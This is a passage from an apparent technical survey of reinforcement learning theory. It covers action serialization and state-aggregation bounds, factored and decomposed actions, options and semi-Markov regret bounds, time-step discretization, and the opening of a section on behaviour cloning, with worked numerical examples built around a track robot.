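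The factor of √d is easy to miss in ordinary testing. Lattimore and colleagues note that in supervised learning, where a program predicts labels for examples drawn from a fixed source, the average squared error approaches roughly ε² with enough data, without a factor of d. A reinforcement learner instead picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. A low average error on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that a policy based on the same features will be good.

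Perfect features do not always help either. Du and colleagues show that learning can take exponentially many runs even if a weighted sum of the features identifies the best action in every state by a clear margin. Features that represent the optimal action values exactly are enough when the environment is deterministic, but Du and colleagues left open whether they are enough in general. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári showed in 2020 that they are not, by proving another exponential lower bound. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an account of a lecture by Kakade, presents this result as the reason why even the counterpart of linear regression is hard in reinforcement learning.

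## Splitting one large choice into several small ones

In Hutter's bound on the number of states, the number of actions is the exponent, so 16 joint actions make the bound enormous even for a small robot. But the robot's 16 actions are the combinations of four on-off decisions, which a learner could make one after another. Replacing one choice among many actions with a sequence of choices among few is called *serialization*. Language models do something similar when they write an answer one token at a time.

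Majeed and Hutter (2020) prove that serialization, which they call "sequentialization", preserves the best policy in any environment and changes its value only by a known factor. Serialization also greatly reduces the number of states that Hutter's map needs, but it makes the tabular sample bound worse.

### Codes and buffers

The construction begins with a code that gives every action its own string of d symbols, and the theorems hold for any such code. If the symbols are bits, d is log₂|A| rounded up, so the robot's actions need four bits, one for each actuator. If the number of actions is not a power of two, the designer adds duplicates. For example, the designer can turn five actions into eight by adding three copies of the fifth under new names.

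A buffer sits between the learner and the environment, and the learner sends it one symbol at a time. After each of the first d − 1 symbols, the buffer repeats the last observation and returns a reward of 0. After the last symbol, it looks up the action the symbols encode, carries it out and passes on the real observation and reward. For example, the learner might send 1, 0, 0, 1 to drive forward with the gripper closed, and the motor starts only after the fourth bit.

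Since d small steps now make up one real step, the discount factor for a small step has to be λ = γ^(1/d). With γ = 0.9 and d = 4, λ is 0.974. The horizon, 1/(1−λ), grows from 10 to 38 steps, although the robot makes its deliveries no later than before.

### Why the values keep their order

Under any policy, the serialized robot's first real reward comes with the fourth symbol and has weight λ³. The next has weight λ⁷, which equals γλ³, and the one after that has weight γ²λ³. In the original problem, the same rewards have weights 1, γ and γ². At the start of each real action, every policy's value is therefore λ^(d−1) times its original value, a factor of 0.924 for the robot.

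Partway through a choice, less delay remains, so the factor is closer to 1. Suppose the learner has fixed the first i symbols. The remaining small steps earn nothing and involve no chance, so the best it can do is complete the string with the best action still available. The optimal value is then

γ^((d−i)/d) · max Q*(h, a),

where Q* is the optimal action value in the original problem and the maximum runs over the actions whose code begins with those i symbols. Suppose the best action uses the forward motor and is worth 5 points, while the best action without it is worth 4. The two options for the first bit are then worth 4.62 and 3.70. Both have shrunk by the same factor, so a learner that picks the larger number still picks the right bit.

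Dividing by the same factor converts an error in the serialized problem into an error in the original one. A serialized policy that is within γ^((d−1)/d)·ε of the best at the start of a real action is therefore within ε of the best in the original problem. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 points there, the robot's serialized policy has to be within 0.0924 points of the best.

Serialization is thus an equivalent reformulation, provided the learner can see the symbols it has already sent. For example, a policy that switches both motors on half the time and both off the other half can choose the first bit at random and then copy it for the second. Two controllers that cannot see each other's random choices could not do this.

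The rescaling is a convenience. A designer could leave the small steps undiscounted and apply γ only when the buffer releases an action. The values of partial choices would then equal the original values, but theorems that assume a constant discount factor below 1 would no longer apply directly.

### The binary bound

Hutter's grid of rounded action values has one axis per action. With a slight improvement to his constant, from 3 to 2, the number of cells is at most

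(2 / (ε(1−γ)³))^|A|

where ε is the accepted loss in points. Let γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible value. Each axis then has 20,000 intervals, and 16 axes give 6.6 × 10⁶⁸ states.

In the serialized problem there are only two actions, so the grid has two axes. Its intervals have to be finer, because the discount factor is now λ and the accepted loss is ε′ = λ^(d−1)ε. The number of states is at most

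(2 / (ε′(1−λ)³))².

For the robot this gives 1.2 million intervals per axis and 1.5 × 10¹² states.

Majeed and Hutter then rewrite this bound in terms of the original γ and ε, using two inequalities. Since λ^(d−1) is at least λᵈ = γ, ε′ is at least γε. And since e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1+x), 1−λ is at least (1−γ)/(d+1−γ). Substituting both gives 4(d+1−γ)⁶/(γ²ε²(1−γ)⁶), and the published theorem rounds this to

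4⌈1−γ+log₂|A|⌉⁶ / (γ²ε²(1−γ)⁶).

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For 16 actions, 4.1 becomes 5 and the bound is 7.7 × 10¹² states. With ten actuators, the robot would have 1,024 actions. The bound for joint actions would then be about 10⁴⁴⁰⁴, and the binary bound would be 8.7 × 10¹⁴.

When a problem has only two actions, serialization changes nothing, because one bit already encodes the action. The original bound of 4 × 10⁸ states therefore still applies, but the published formula for serialized problems gives 3.2 × 10¹⁰, 79 times as many. Rounding 1.1 up to 2 before taking the sixth power accounts for a factor of 36, and the two inequalities account for the rest. An engineer who compared the two published formulas would wrongly conclude that serialization had made the problem harder.

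### What improved

The bound drops from 10⁶⁸ to 10¹² because the robot makes several small choices instead of choosing among 16 joint actions, not because its environment is simpler or the discount factor is larger. If the robot kept its 16 joint actions but used λ and ε′, the bound would rise to about 3 × 10⁹⁷.

The binary version improves the representation. In the original construction, the robot looks up one state that has to record the approximate values of all 16 actions, whereas in the binary version it looks up four states in succession, each of which records only two values. The map now takes the partial choice as an input as well as the history, and the policy uses the map d times for every real action. The two bounds therefore count different things, although both are correct.

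The problem of finding the map also remains, because the theorem proves only that one exists.

Majeed and Hutter warn that the bound is still "huge" for any reasonable γ and ε. They also ask whether serialization is needed at all. They argue that a small map for the serialized problem yields a small map on the original histories, which suggests that a direct construction with a similar bound should exist. They don't have one, and Majeed's August 2021 thesis lists the question as open.

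Four months later, Majeed and Hutter (2021) gave a partial answer in *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions*. They returned to the coarser map Hutter had wanted to use, which records only the best action and its approximate value. Small errors in the map's surrogate MDP can lead to choices that are terrible after a few of the merged histories.

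Their remedy is to also record the set of all nearly optimal actions. If two histories share a state only when these sets match, any action outside the set is worse than the best action by a clear margin after every history merged into that state. This margin is larger than the surrogate's errors, so the surrogate never chooses such an action.

This direct construction needs one interval for the value, one of |A| possible best actions and one of 2^(|A|−1) sets. The bound is still exponential in the number of actions, but with a base of 2 instead of 20,000. With serialization, it grows only as the cube of log |A|. The table gives the bounds for γ = 0.9 and an accepted loss of 0.1 points.

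| Construction | 2 actions | 16 actions | 1,024 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All action values, joint actions | 4 × 10⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁶⁸ | about 10⁴⁴⁰⁴ |
| All action values, binary choices (2020) | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 7.7 × 10¹² | 8.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Near-optimal sets, joint actions (2021) | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10³¹⁵ |
| Near-optimal sets, binary choices (2021) | 2.4 × 10⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁸ |

For the robot, the direct construction of 2021 needs about 400 times fewer states than the serialized construction of 2020. At these settings, it needs fewer states for up to 24 actions. A better choice of what to record could therefore have provided much of the apparent benefit of serialization at this size.

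Serialization still makes an enormous difference for large action sets. Majeed and Hutter suspect their last bound may be the smallest possible for maps of this kind, but they have no matching lower bound. It is again an open question whether a direct construction can equal their bound.

### A bound that gets worse

In an ordinary MDP, the designer already has a small set of states and doesn't need Hutter's map. Serialization adds states because the learner must remember which symbols it has sent since the last real action. With four bits per action, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible partial strings, including the empty one. In general, |O| original states become |O|(|A|−1) states. Majeed and Hutter prove that the result is still an MDP, so the usual theorems apply.

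For the robot, 100 states with 16 actions each become 1,500 states with two actions each. The number of state-action pairs rises from 1,600 to 3,000, a factor of 30/16. The horizon becomes about four times as long, and the tabular bound grows with the cube of the horizon, so the bound worsens by a factor of roughly (30/16) × 4³ = 120.

With the exact λ and ε′, and with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 as before, Zurek and Chen's formula gives 3.8 trillion samples instead of 29 billion, or 131 times as many. This is a rough calculation, not a result from the literature.

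The calculation treats all 30 state-action pairs for each original state as unknown and possibly random. But 14 of them only store a bit, and the code specifies exactly what they do. The other 16 are the original actions. A learner that samples only these 16 and plans exactly will find the same policies from the same data as a learner that uses the original actions without serializing them, so the original 29 billion samples are still enough. The bound grows because the theorem covers every MDP with 1,500 states and two actions, including many that are much harder to learn than the serialized robot problem.

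Serialization can therefore improve one guarantee by 56 orders of magnitude and worsen another by two, for the same robot and code. Anyone who cites either number in a safety argument needs to state which representation it refers to and what prior information the learner has about that representation.

Majeed and Hutter expect serialization to help algorithms such as Q-learning when there are very many actions, because these algorithms learn the value of one step from their estimate of the next. They expect less benefit for some kinds of tree search. Their paper contains no experiments on either.

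### The same problem, but a different plan

The idea is older than its use in state aggregation. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) traces it to a 1996 book by Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis. The paper addresses the amount of computation needed for planning, particularly for *rollout*. A rollout planner starts with a simple base policy, simulates taking each available action and then following that policy, and chooses the action with the best result.

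If an action has m components with s options each, the planner may have to compare sᵐ actions at every step. In one of Bertsekas's examples, spiders chase a fly across a grid and each spider has up to five moves. Ten spiders can have about 9.8 million joint moves. If they choose in turn, the planner compares at most 5 × 10 = 50 options. The first spider chooses assuming that the others will follow the base policy. The second knows the first one's choice and makes the same assumption about the remaining eight, and so on.

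Serialization adds intermediate states here too, but they add almost no computation because the planner only deals with its current state. Bertsekas proves that choosing in turn keeps the main guarantee of ordinary rollout, which is that the resulting policy never does worse than the base policy.

But the two planners can arrive at different policies. Suppose lifting a crate takes two robots. They earn 2 points if both lift, 1 if both rest and 0 if only one lifts. Under the base policy, both rest. A planner that compares joint actions has both lift. A planner that chooses one robot's action at a time starts with the first robot and assumes the second will rest. Lifting would then earn 0 and resting 1, so the first robot rests, and the second rests for the same reason.

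Bertsekas calls such a base policy agent-by-agent optimal, since no agent can improve it alone. He thinks a practical base policy is unlikely to have this property, because base policies are usually simple rules.

The crate example is consistent with the equivalence proof. An exact planner for the serialized problem evaluates each of the first robot's options by assuming that the second robot then makes the best choice, so it finds the joint lift. The equivalence covers optimal values and the values of given policies, but an approximate algorithm can still return different policies for two equivalent problems. A guarantee relative to a base policy doesn't reflect this difference.

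*Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) applies this method to computer services that run on many copies, or replicas, of the same program. At each step, a controller decides which replicas to restart. With 70 replicas there are 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, possible decisions, but the number of options the serialized planner compares grows only in proportion to the number of replicas.

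In one version, each replica's controller also uses precomputed signals to predict the others' choices, so all the controllers can decide in parallel. In simulations and on a physical testbed, the method achieved a lower cost than the recovery policies now in use and scaled to 70 replicas. The proofs guarantee an approximate improvement over the base policy under stated conditions.

The controllers cannot see directly which replicas have failed, so they work with a probability for every combination of failures. That is another 2⁷⁰ numbers, far too many to store, and choosing restarts one at a time doesn't reduce them. If replicas failed independently, 70 probabilities would be enough, but one failure makes others more likely, for instance when replicas share an operating system with the same weakness.

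### When the parts really are independent

Serialization requires no assumptions about the environment because later choices can depend on earlier ones. Larger savings are possible if the components of an action affect separate parts of the world.

In a *factored MDP*, the state consists of several variables, and the next value of each depends on only a few other variables and action components. Suppose there are ten state variables and ten actuators, each either on or off. A full table has 2²⁰ (about a million) state-action pairs. If each variable depends on only two variables and one actuator, ten tables with eight rows each describe all the transitions. The learner then needs less data because it has fewer unknown quantities to estimate, whereas serialization alone only rearranges the same unknown quantities.

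*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) extends this idea to problems whose transitions and rewards split only approximately. The designer can use a smaller model, but the dependencies it omits cause error that more data does not remove.

*Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out how independent the components of an action must be for different methods to work. If the transitions and rewards both split into separate problems, the value of a joint action is exactly the sum of one value per component. A learner can then choose each component separately and still find the best joint action.

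The track robot doesn't meet this condition. Its motors determine its position, and its arm and gripper determine whether it holds a part, but the reward for a delivery depends on both. The lifting robots don't meet it either. If their rewards were a sum of one number per robot, the rewards for "both rest" and "both lift" would add up to the same total as the rewards for the two mixed cases, but the first total is 1 + 2 = 3 and the second is 0 + 0 = 0.

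Lee and colleagues also study an intermediate case, in which each component controls its own state variables but the rewards may depend on all of them. They evaluate one component at a time while the others follow their current policies. This converges, but only to a policy that no single component can improve on its own, which is the kind of policy the lifting robots get stuck at. To guarantee the best joint policy, they must assume *monotonicity*, meaning that a change to one component is an improvement exactly when it improves the joint action.

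They also assume that anything an action causes could have happened, with some probability, without it. This assumption fails for the track robot too, because a part never ends up in the gripper while the gripper is idle.

Violating the assumptions removes the guarantee, but the method may still be useful. In experiments on two-dimensional control tasks and hospital records of sepsis treatment, Lee and colleagues' method learned from less data than the alternatives they tested. A user of such a system would need to know whether the developers checked for independence or assumed it.

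### Serialized and factored actions in deep learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent values and policies, and few of the guarantees above apply to it directly. Flavin and Sen (2026), in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, provide the broadest recent comparison, with 220 combinations of task, algorithm and type of action, each run five times. They tested four main ways of handling an action with several components:

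- a single output for every joint action;
- a separate network for each component;
- a shared network with a separate output for each component;
- serialized choice, in which each component depends on those already chosen.

Serialized choice performed best overall, but its results depended on the learning algorithm. It was the most reliable option for methods that learn from stored experience. With PPO, which adjusts the policy's probabilities using only fresh experience, Flavin and Sen got better results by choosing the components separately and improving the *critic*, the network that estimates how good each choice was. They suspect that serialized choice adds noise in PPO because each component receives the earlier components' random choices as inputs.

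In one small test task, PPO scored 6.7 after 100,000 steps with an ordinary critic, and between 82 and 89 with critics that gave each component its own share of the credit. The task suits such critics unusually well because, in any given state, its reward is exactly a sum of one term per component, and actions have no effect on later states. The gains on the more realistic tasks were smaller, and all the tasks were fairly simple simulations.

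Serialized choice was also slower, since each component has to wait for the one before. Joint choice involves far more arithmetic, but Flavin and Sen note that it is often the fastest in practice, because graphics processors handle one large operation more efficiently than many small ones in sequence. Counting operations, as theorists do, can therefore rank methods incorrectly by running time.

Recent applications range from making each small choice depend on all the earlier ones to making the choices independently. *Learning from Suboptimal Data in Continuous Control via Auto-Regressive Soft Q-Network* (2025) describes a method that divides each continuous action dimension into coarse intervals, then divides the chosen interval more finely, and selects the dimensions in turn. With three levels of five intervals, an arm with seven joints would have about 5 × 10¹⁴ joint actions, but selecting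 one would take only 21 choices among five options. All 21 choices belong to a single decision step, so the task's horizon stays the same.

In *Bridging Atomistic Simulation and Experimental Processing Timescales with Goal-Directed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy moves an oxygen molecule by first choosing a direction. It then chooses the distance and the molecule's orientation, which each depend on the direction but not on each other. The direction comes first because how far the molecule can move depends on what lies in its path.

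*Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller that sets several parameters of a search algorithm at once by picking the best value for each separately. This keeps the number of outputs small, but it explicitly assumes that the parameters are independent.

The order of the choices is one of the least understood parts of these designs. Majeed and Hutter's theorems hold for any code, because an optimal planner takes all the later symbols into account. They add that the code could matter in practice, for instance by making the best strings easier to learn, and that it may become critical when the learner also has to find its own state map. Flavin and Sen likewise leave open whether the order has a large effect in general.

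## Planning with actions that last many steps

Serialization makes a problem's steps smaller, but a designer can also make them larger by letting the learner choose whole stretches of behaviour, such as "drive to the bin", instead of single motor commands. The learner then makes fewer decisions, which tends to shrink the bound. But it can no longer follow policies that those stretches cannot express, so the smaller bound may be relative to a weaker competitor.

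### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, used the term *option* for a course of action that can last many steps. An option has three parts: the states in which it may start, the policy it follows, and the probability that it stops in each state. Their examples include picking up an object and going to lunch. The option's policy still responds to the state at every step, but the agent chooses a new option only when the current one stops. A single action is an option that always stops after one step.

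Suppose the track robot has two options. In "fetch", it drives to the shelf and grips a part, and in "deliver", it drives to the bin and drops the part. The learner now decides only where an option ends, so after the first choice it needs just two of the 100 states. A delivery takes longer when the motors stall, so the time between decisions now varies.

The result is a *semi-Markov decision process*. At each decision, the current state and the chosen option determine the probabilities of the next decision state, the reward collected on the way and the time taken, regardless of what happened earlier. Under discounting, an option that lasts τ steps multiplies all later value by γ^τ. Between decisions, the robot's action depends on both its state and the option that is running.

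### When options speed up learning

Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, proved the first regret bound for learning with options. The designer supplies the options, and the learner must learn which to use in each state. For each state and option, it estimates the next states, rewards and durations, with a margin of error around each estimate. It assumes the most favourable model within those margins and follows that model's best policy until it has doubled its data on some state-option pair, then recalculates.

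If rewards per step lie between 0 and 1 and no option lasts longer than T_max steps, the regret among the options is at most of order

D·S·√(O·n) + T_max·√(S·O·n),

ignoring logarithms. S is the number of states where options start or end, O is the number of options, and n is the number of decisions. D is the *diameter*, the expected time that the fastest policy needs between the two states that are hardest to travel between. It counts real time steps, not decisions. The matching bound for single actions is D·S·√(A·T) over T steps. Options can therefore help because n is smaller than T, and the uncertainty about how long they last mostly adds to the bound instead of multiplying it.

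The diameter is finite only if the learner can get from every decision state to every other. The robot's track does not meet this condition, because the robot cannot get back from the floor.

Fruit and Lazaric compare the two upper bounds, which is reasonable because they derived both in similar ways. Options have the smaller bound, for large n, if all of these conditions hold:

- the best policy over options earns as much as the best policy over single actions;
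- there are no more options than actions;
- every option has a maximum length, which is at most D√S;
- every option lasts more than (1 + α)² steps on average, where α is the factor by which the options lengthen the diameter.

For example, if the options double the diameter, each must last more than nine steps on average. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Fruit and Lazaric expect options to help in other cases too.

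The condition on maximum length excludes any option that can visit the same state twice before it stops, since such an option has no maximum length. "Deliver" is one, because the robot's motors can stall any number of times in a row. For these options, the bound gains a term that grows with √(log n), and it eventually exceeds the bound for single actions. Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether this is a real weakness of options or an artifact of the proof. An engineer could avoid the problem by giving "deliver" a timeout.

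A test of the theory uses a square grid with d cells on each side. The learner earns a reward at a target cell and then restarts in a random cell. Each option moves the learner in one direction and is equally likely to stop after any number of steps from 1 to m. There are four options and four actions, and the set of states is the same with either, so any gain from using options must come from how the learner moves around.

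Away from the walls, the ratio of the two bounds is roughly (1 + 2m²/d)·√(2/(m+1)). The first factor raises the ratio because the diameter is longer, and the second lowers it because there are fewer decisions. The best m is about √d. On a grid with 100 cells per side, a slightly more exact formula gives a ratio of 0.64 for m = 7 and 1.4 for m = 30. Measured regret also fell at first as the options got longer, then rose above its level without options.

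Changing the stopping rule removes the benefit. Fruit and Lazaric find that if every option moves exactly m steps, the best policy is still available, but the learner may be unable to reach a neighbouring cell without waiting for a random restart. The diameter grows by a factor of 1 + m², which is 50 for m = 7, and no m satisfies their condition. Options can therefore slow learning even when they leave the best policy available.

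### The competitor in the definition of regret

In most applications the options do exclude something. The cost follows from the definition of regret. Suppose a learner collects a total reward R over T steps. Its regret in the original problem is T times the best possible average reward per step, minus R. Its regret in the option problem is T times the best average that any policy over options can reach, minus the same R. Subtracting one from the other gives

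regret in the original problem = regret in the option problem + T·(V* − V*_options).

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) states the identity in this form and credits it to Fruit and Lazaric. It calls the two V* terms maximum values, but the units match only if they are averages per step, as in Fruit and Lazaric's original.

Suppose the best policy over single actions delivers a part every 20 steps, an average of 0.05 per step, and the best policy over options delivers one every 25 steps, an average of 0.04. The gap is 0.01 per step, so over a million steps even a learner with zero regret in the option problem would deliver 40,000 parts instead of 50,000.

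A restricted learner may still be the better choice for a short run. Suppose the regret bound is 50√T with single actions and 10√T with options, and the gap is again 0.01 per step. After a million steps, the total is 50,000 for single actions and 20,000 for options, including the gap. The totals are equal at 16 million steps. After 100 million, the total is 500,000 for single actions and 1.1 million for options. If a paper reported only the 10√T term, options would appear better by a factor of five at every length.

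Regret is an optimal value minus what the learner earned, so its meaning depends on which policies the optimum ranges over. If those policies can only choose among the given *options*, as in the semi-Markov process, regret omits the gap between the best of them and the best policy over single-step actions. Fruit and Lazaric include this gap as a separate term. Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms*, leave it out of their main bound and explain in a remark after the theorems that it must be added. Their values are totals per episode, so the gap counts once per episode.

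Matthews and colleagues try to reduce the gap by giving the learner more behaviours to choose from. They tested their method on the dungeon game NetHack, where a successful game takes tens of thousands of turns. They defined five simple rewards, for exploring, going back up a level, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. A high-level policy sets weights on these rewards, and a low-level policy tries to maximize the weighted sum for a while. The method learned more slowly than its competitors at first, overtook them after about 5 billion steps, and finished ahead after 40 billion. It generally improved when more rewards were added, whereas an earlier method that had to pick one reward at a time got worse.

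The experiment also casts doubt on the usual explanation for such gains, that fewer decisions make it easier to plan far ahead. Changing the high-level policy's discount factor made little difference. Even with a factor near 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps, the method beat ordinary PPO with a horizon of 2,000. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from better exploration. The experiment covers only one game and one method, but the result is consistent with Fruit and Lazaric's account of their grid.

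### Learning the options as well

*A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning* (Drappo, Restelli and Metelli, 2024) first improves the regret bound for the case considered so far, in which the designer supplies finished options. With S states, O options and an average of d decisions per episode, the bound over K episodes of H steps is of order H√(SOKd). The bound for A single actions is of order H√(SAKH). With 4 options instead of 16 actions and 10 decisions in an episode of 100 steps, the ratio of the first bound to the second is √(40/1600), or about 0.16. This ratio compares only the leading terms, and with 100 states the leading term for options dominates the rest of its bound only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ episodes.

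The designer may know where options should start and stop but not what they should do in between. In their 2023 paper, Drappo and colleagues had the learner first learn each option's policy separately, then learn to choose among the finished options. The resulting regret grows as K^(2/3), which is worse than the usual √K. The 2024 algorithm restores √K by alternating between improving the choice among options and improving their policies. It holds one fixed while it improves the other, and each phase is twice as long as the one before.

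Relative to the lower bound for single actions, the new regret is

C₁·√(Od/(AH)) + C₂·√(Oα³),

where α is now the longest option's share of the episode. In the example above, with α = 0.1, this comes to 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22 if C₁ and C₂ are both 1. But these coefficients measure how badly the data gathered under one level's current policy can cover what the best policy needs. They can grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the smallest probability with which any policy visits any state at any given time step. If p is 0.01 and both coefficients reach 100, the ratio is 22 and the advantage is gone. Drappo and colleagues do not know whether the coefficients are necessary.

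The theorem also assumes that the best behaviour within each option, taken alone, is part of the best overall behaviour. The paper's example is a taxi, for which the best route between two points is the same whatever the rest of the job involves. The assumption would fail for the track robot if the fastest way to the shelf left it moving too quickly to grip a part. The two bounds are also hard to compare, because the lower bound for single actions comes from the hardest problems of a given size, while the new upper bound covers only problems that satisfy this assumption. An ordinary learner might also do better on those problems. Regret is still measured against the best combination of choices and policies that the given starting and stopping rules allow.

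Another approach is to learn what the options represent from recorded behaviour. Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026) do this in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* with a neural network that turns the current state and a target state into a code for an option. They call the code *control-sufficient* if two targets share a code only when the same actions are best for both. An earlier method grouped targets by their value alone, so a target five steps to the left could share a code with one five steps to the right. Grouping by exact optimal action values avoids this, as it did for merged states. The trained network only approximates those values, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

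### Bounding what an abstraction can lose

The identity gives the loss that results from a given gap, but not the size of the gap. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) limits the gap by comparing the original problem with a small model that the designer builds in advance. The model divides the original states into blocks, such as the rooms of a building, and each of its actions represents a move from one block to another.

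The model is *realizable* if, for each of these moves, some option can carry it out from every state where the robot might enter the block. The option must come within α of the model's reward for the move and within β of the model's probability of reaching each other block, both scaled to between 0 and 1. Later arrivals count for less, so at a discount factor of 0.95 an 11-step trip has a weight of 0.57 and a 21-step trip has a weight of 0.34. If one door to a room is 11 steps from the exit and another is 21, no single number describes both well, and the designer may need to divide the room differently.

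The model must also be optimistic, meaning that it never underestimates what an option could achieve. Together, the two conditions guarantee that the options for the model's best policy lose at most

(α(1−γ̄) + βB) / ((1−γ)²(1−γ̄))

compared with the best policy in the *original* problem. B is the number of blocks and γ̄ is the model's own discount factor. The number of original states does not appear, so the bound also applies to very large problems. For three blocks, with γ = γ̄ = 0.9 and α = β = 0.001, the loss is at most 3.1 points out of a possible 10. With both discount factors at 0.99, the bound is about 3,000 points when no policy can earn more than 100.

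A smaller γ̄ would shorten the horizon, but Cipollone and colleagues prove that γ̄ can be smaller than γ only if leaving a block takes a long time and rewards are sparse. If even one option can leave a block in a single step, γ̄ must equal γ. This rules out many natural divisions. For example, a robot that has just entered a stretch of track can usually reverse straight out, so dividing the track into stretches would barely shorten the horizon under this definition.

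The algorithm learns each option separately, and the number of poor episodes grows only linearly with the data needed for one option. But the designer has to supply the blocks and a realizable set of transitions. The algorithm can correct rewards that are too optimistic, but it can't change the blocks.

### Committing and choosing again

A learner that has trained with options doesn't have to finish each one when it is deployed. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compare finishing every option with choosing again at every step. They calculate the returns exactly for a small grid where each step costs one point:

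| The high-level policy is optimal for | Finishes each option | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing each option | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

Finishing every option loses four points in total. Choosing again at deployment recovers one of them, and training the policy to act that way recovers the other three. A mismatch between training and deployment is dangerous, since a policy that is optimal for choosing again scores −14 if it has to finish its options, which is worse than the original policy. Action chunks in imitation learning raise a similar question about when to observe the state again.

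Liu and Jing prove that, in a two-level hierarchy, choosing again before an option finishes never lowers the value of a policy that was optimal when every option ran to completion. This can fail with more levels, because a lower level may optimize a different reward from the level above. The proof and the small grid both hold the options fixed, so any action that no option would take in a given state remains unavailable there.

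In experiments on a grid of four connected rooms with eight options, where each move had a 1/3 chance of going in the wrong direction, the learner took 28.9 steps to reach the goal when it ran each option to its end. With the same policies, it took 23.4 steps when it chose again at every step, and with policies trained for choosing at every step, it took 16.8. But a learner that chose again at every step from the start of training did worse, probably because it explored less. In a simulated running task with two options, switching options early made no detectable difference.

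### Choosing the time step

An engineer who decides how often a controller acts is making a similar choice. A faster controller can do anything a once-a-second controller can by repeating each command. Lengthening the time step therefore removes policies, and the identity above gives the resulting loss. Shortening it makes the actions harder to tell apart, and the first section showed that splitting each second into ten steps can multiply a tabular bound by nearly a thousand.

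Suppose the robot is ten seconds from the bin, carries its last part and never stalls. With γ = 0.9 per second, driving forward is worth 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. If it first reverses for one time step, it loses that step and needs another to make up the distance:

| Time step | Value of forward | Value of reverse | Difference | Difference per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.349 | 0.282 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
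| 0.1 seconds | 0.349 | 0.341 | 0.0073 | 0.073 |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.349 | 0.348 | 0.00073 | 0.073 |

A single action has less effect as the time step shrinks, because the robot can correct it almost at once. In the limit, every action has the same value. An error of 0.01 in a neural network's estimates could be small enough to distinguish forward from reverse with one-second steps, but too large with steps of a tenth of a second.

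In *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) found in theory and in experiments that Q-learning methods fail with small time steps, and they developed a more robust algorithm. A natural remedy is to learn the difference per second (last column of the table), which does not vanish as the time step shrinks. Later work based a continuous-time version of Q-learning on this quantity.

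Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026), in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, asked whether a regret bound can also stay the same as the time step shrinks. An episode that lasts T seconds has H = T/δ steps of length δ. They point to an earlier bound with a factor of H⁴, which grows 10,000-fold when δ becomes ten times smaller, even if T stays the same.

Their own bound grows only as log K over K episodes, and its constants do not depend on the step length δ. It covers systems that drift in a direction set by the action and are also subject to random noise. After k episodes, the error in estimating how values change with the action is of order δ/√k. Near a smooth optimum, the loss per step grows with the square of this error divided by δ, so it is about δ/k. An episode of length T has T/δ steps, so δ cancels and the loss per episode is about T/k. Summing this over K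 episodes gives the log K growth.

The argument requires smooth values and a loss that is roughly quadratic in the error. Blanchet and colleagues verify the conditions for an algorithm that learns a model whose unknown parameters enter linearly, though this adds a log log K factor. In their general setting, the constant has to grow exponentially with the length of the episode in seconds. The theorem limits only the regret, so the data and computation per episode can still increase as the time step shrinks.

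They also measure regret against the best policy for the *same* time step, in a discretized model of the system. An engineer with a very coarse time step could have very low regret by this definition and still have a poor controller. Blanchet and colleagues say so and treat the discretization error as a separate question.

*Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies policies that choose actions at random. If a controller draws a new action at each time step and holds it until the next, then as the time step shrinks, the system's behaviour approaches that of a system in which the actions' effects are averaged according to their probabilities. Suppose a robot moves along a track at one position per second and flips a coin to choose between forward and reverse. If it flips once a second, it will typically end up about ten positions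 from its start after 100 seconds. If it flips a hundred times a second, it will typically end up about one position away. The policy has the same probabilities in both cases, but the robot explores much less of the track when it flips more often.

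## Learning by imitation with discrete, continuous or chunked actions

The learners in the previous sections improve by collecting rewards, but many robots learn from demonstrations instead. In *behaviour cloning*, an expert, often a person with a remote control, performs the task many times, and the learner fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the current state. The learner never sees a reward, but the theory still uses one to measure how much worse the learned policy, the clone, performs than the expert. The expert is therefore the only member of the comparison class, and zero regret means only that the clone performs as well as the expert.

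Regret grows slowly or not at all with the length of the task if actions come from a finite list, such as button presses or the tokens a language model predicts, but it can grow exponentially if actions are real numbers, such as steering angles.

### How mistakes compound

The clone learns from states that the expert visited. A mistake may lead it to a state that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another, a problem called *compounding error*.

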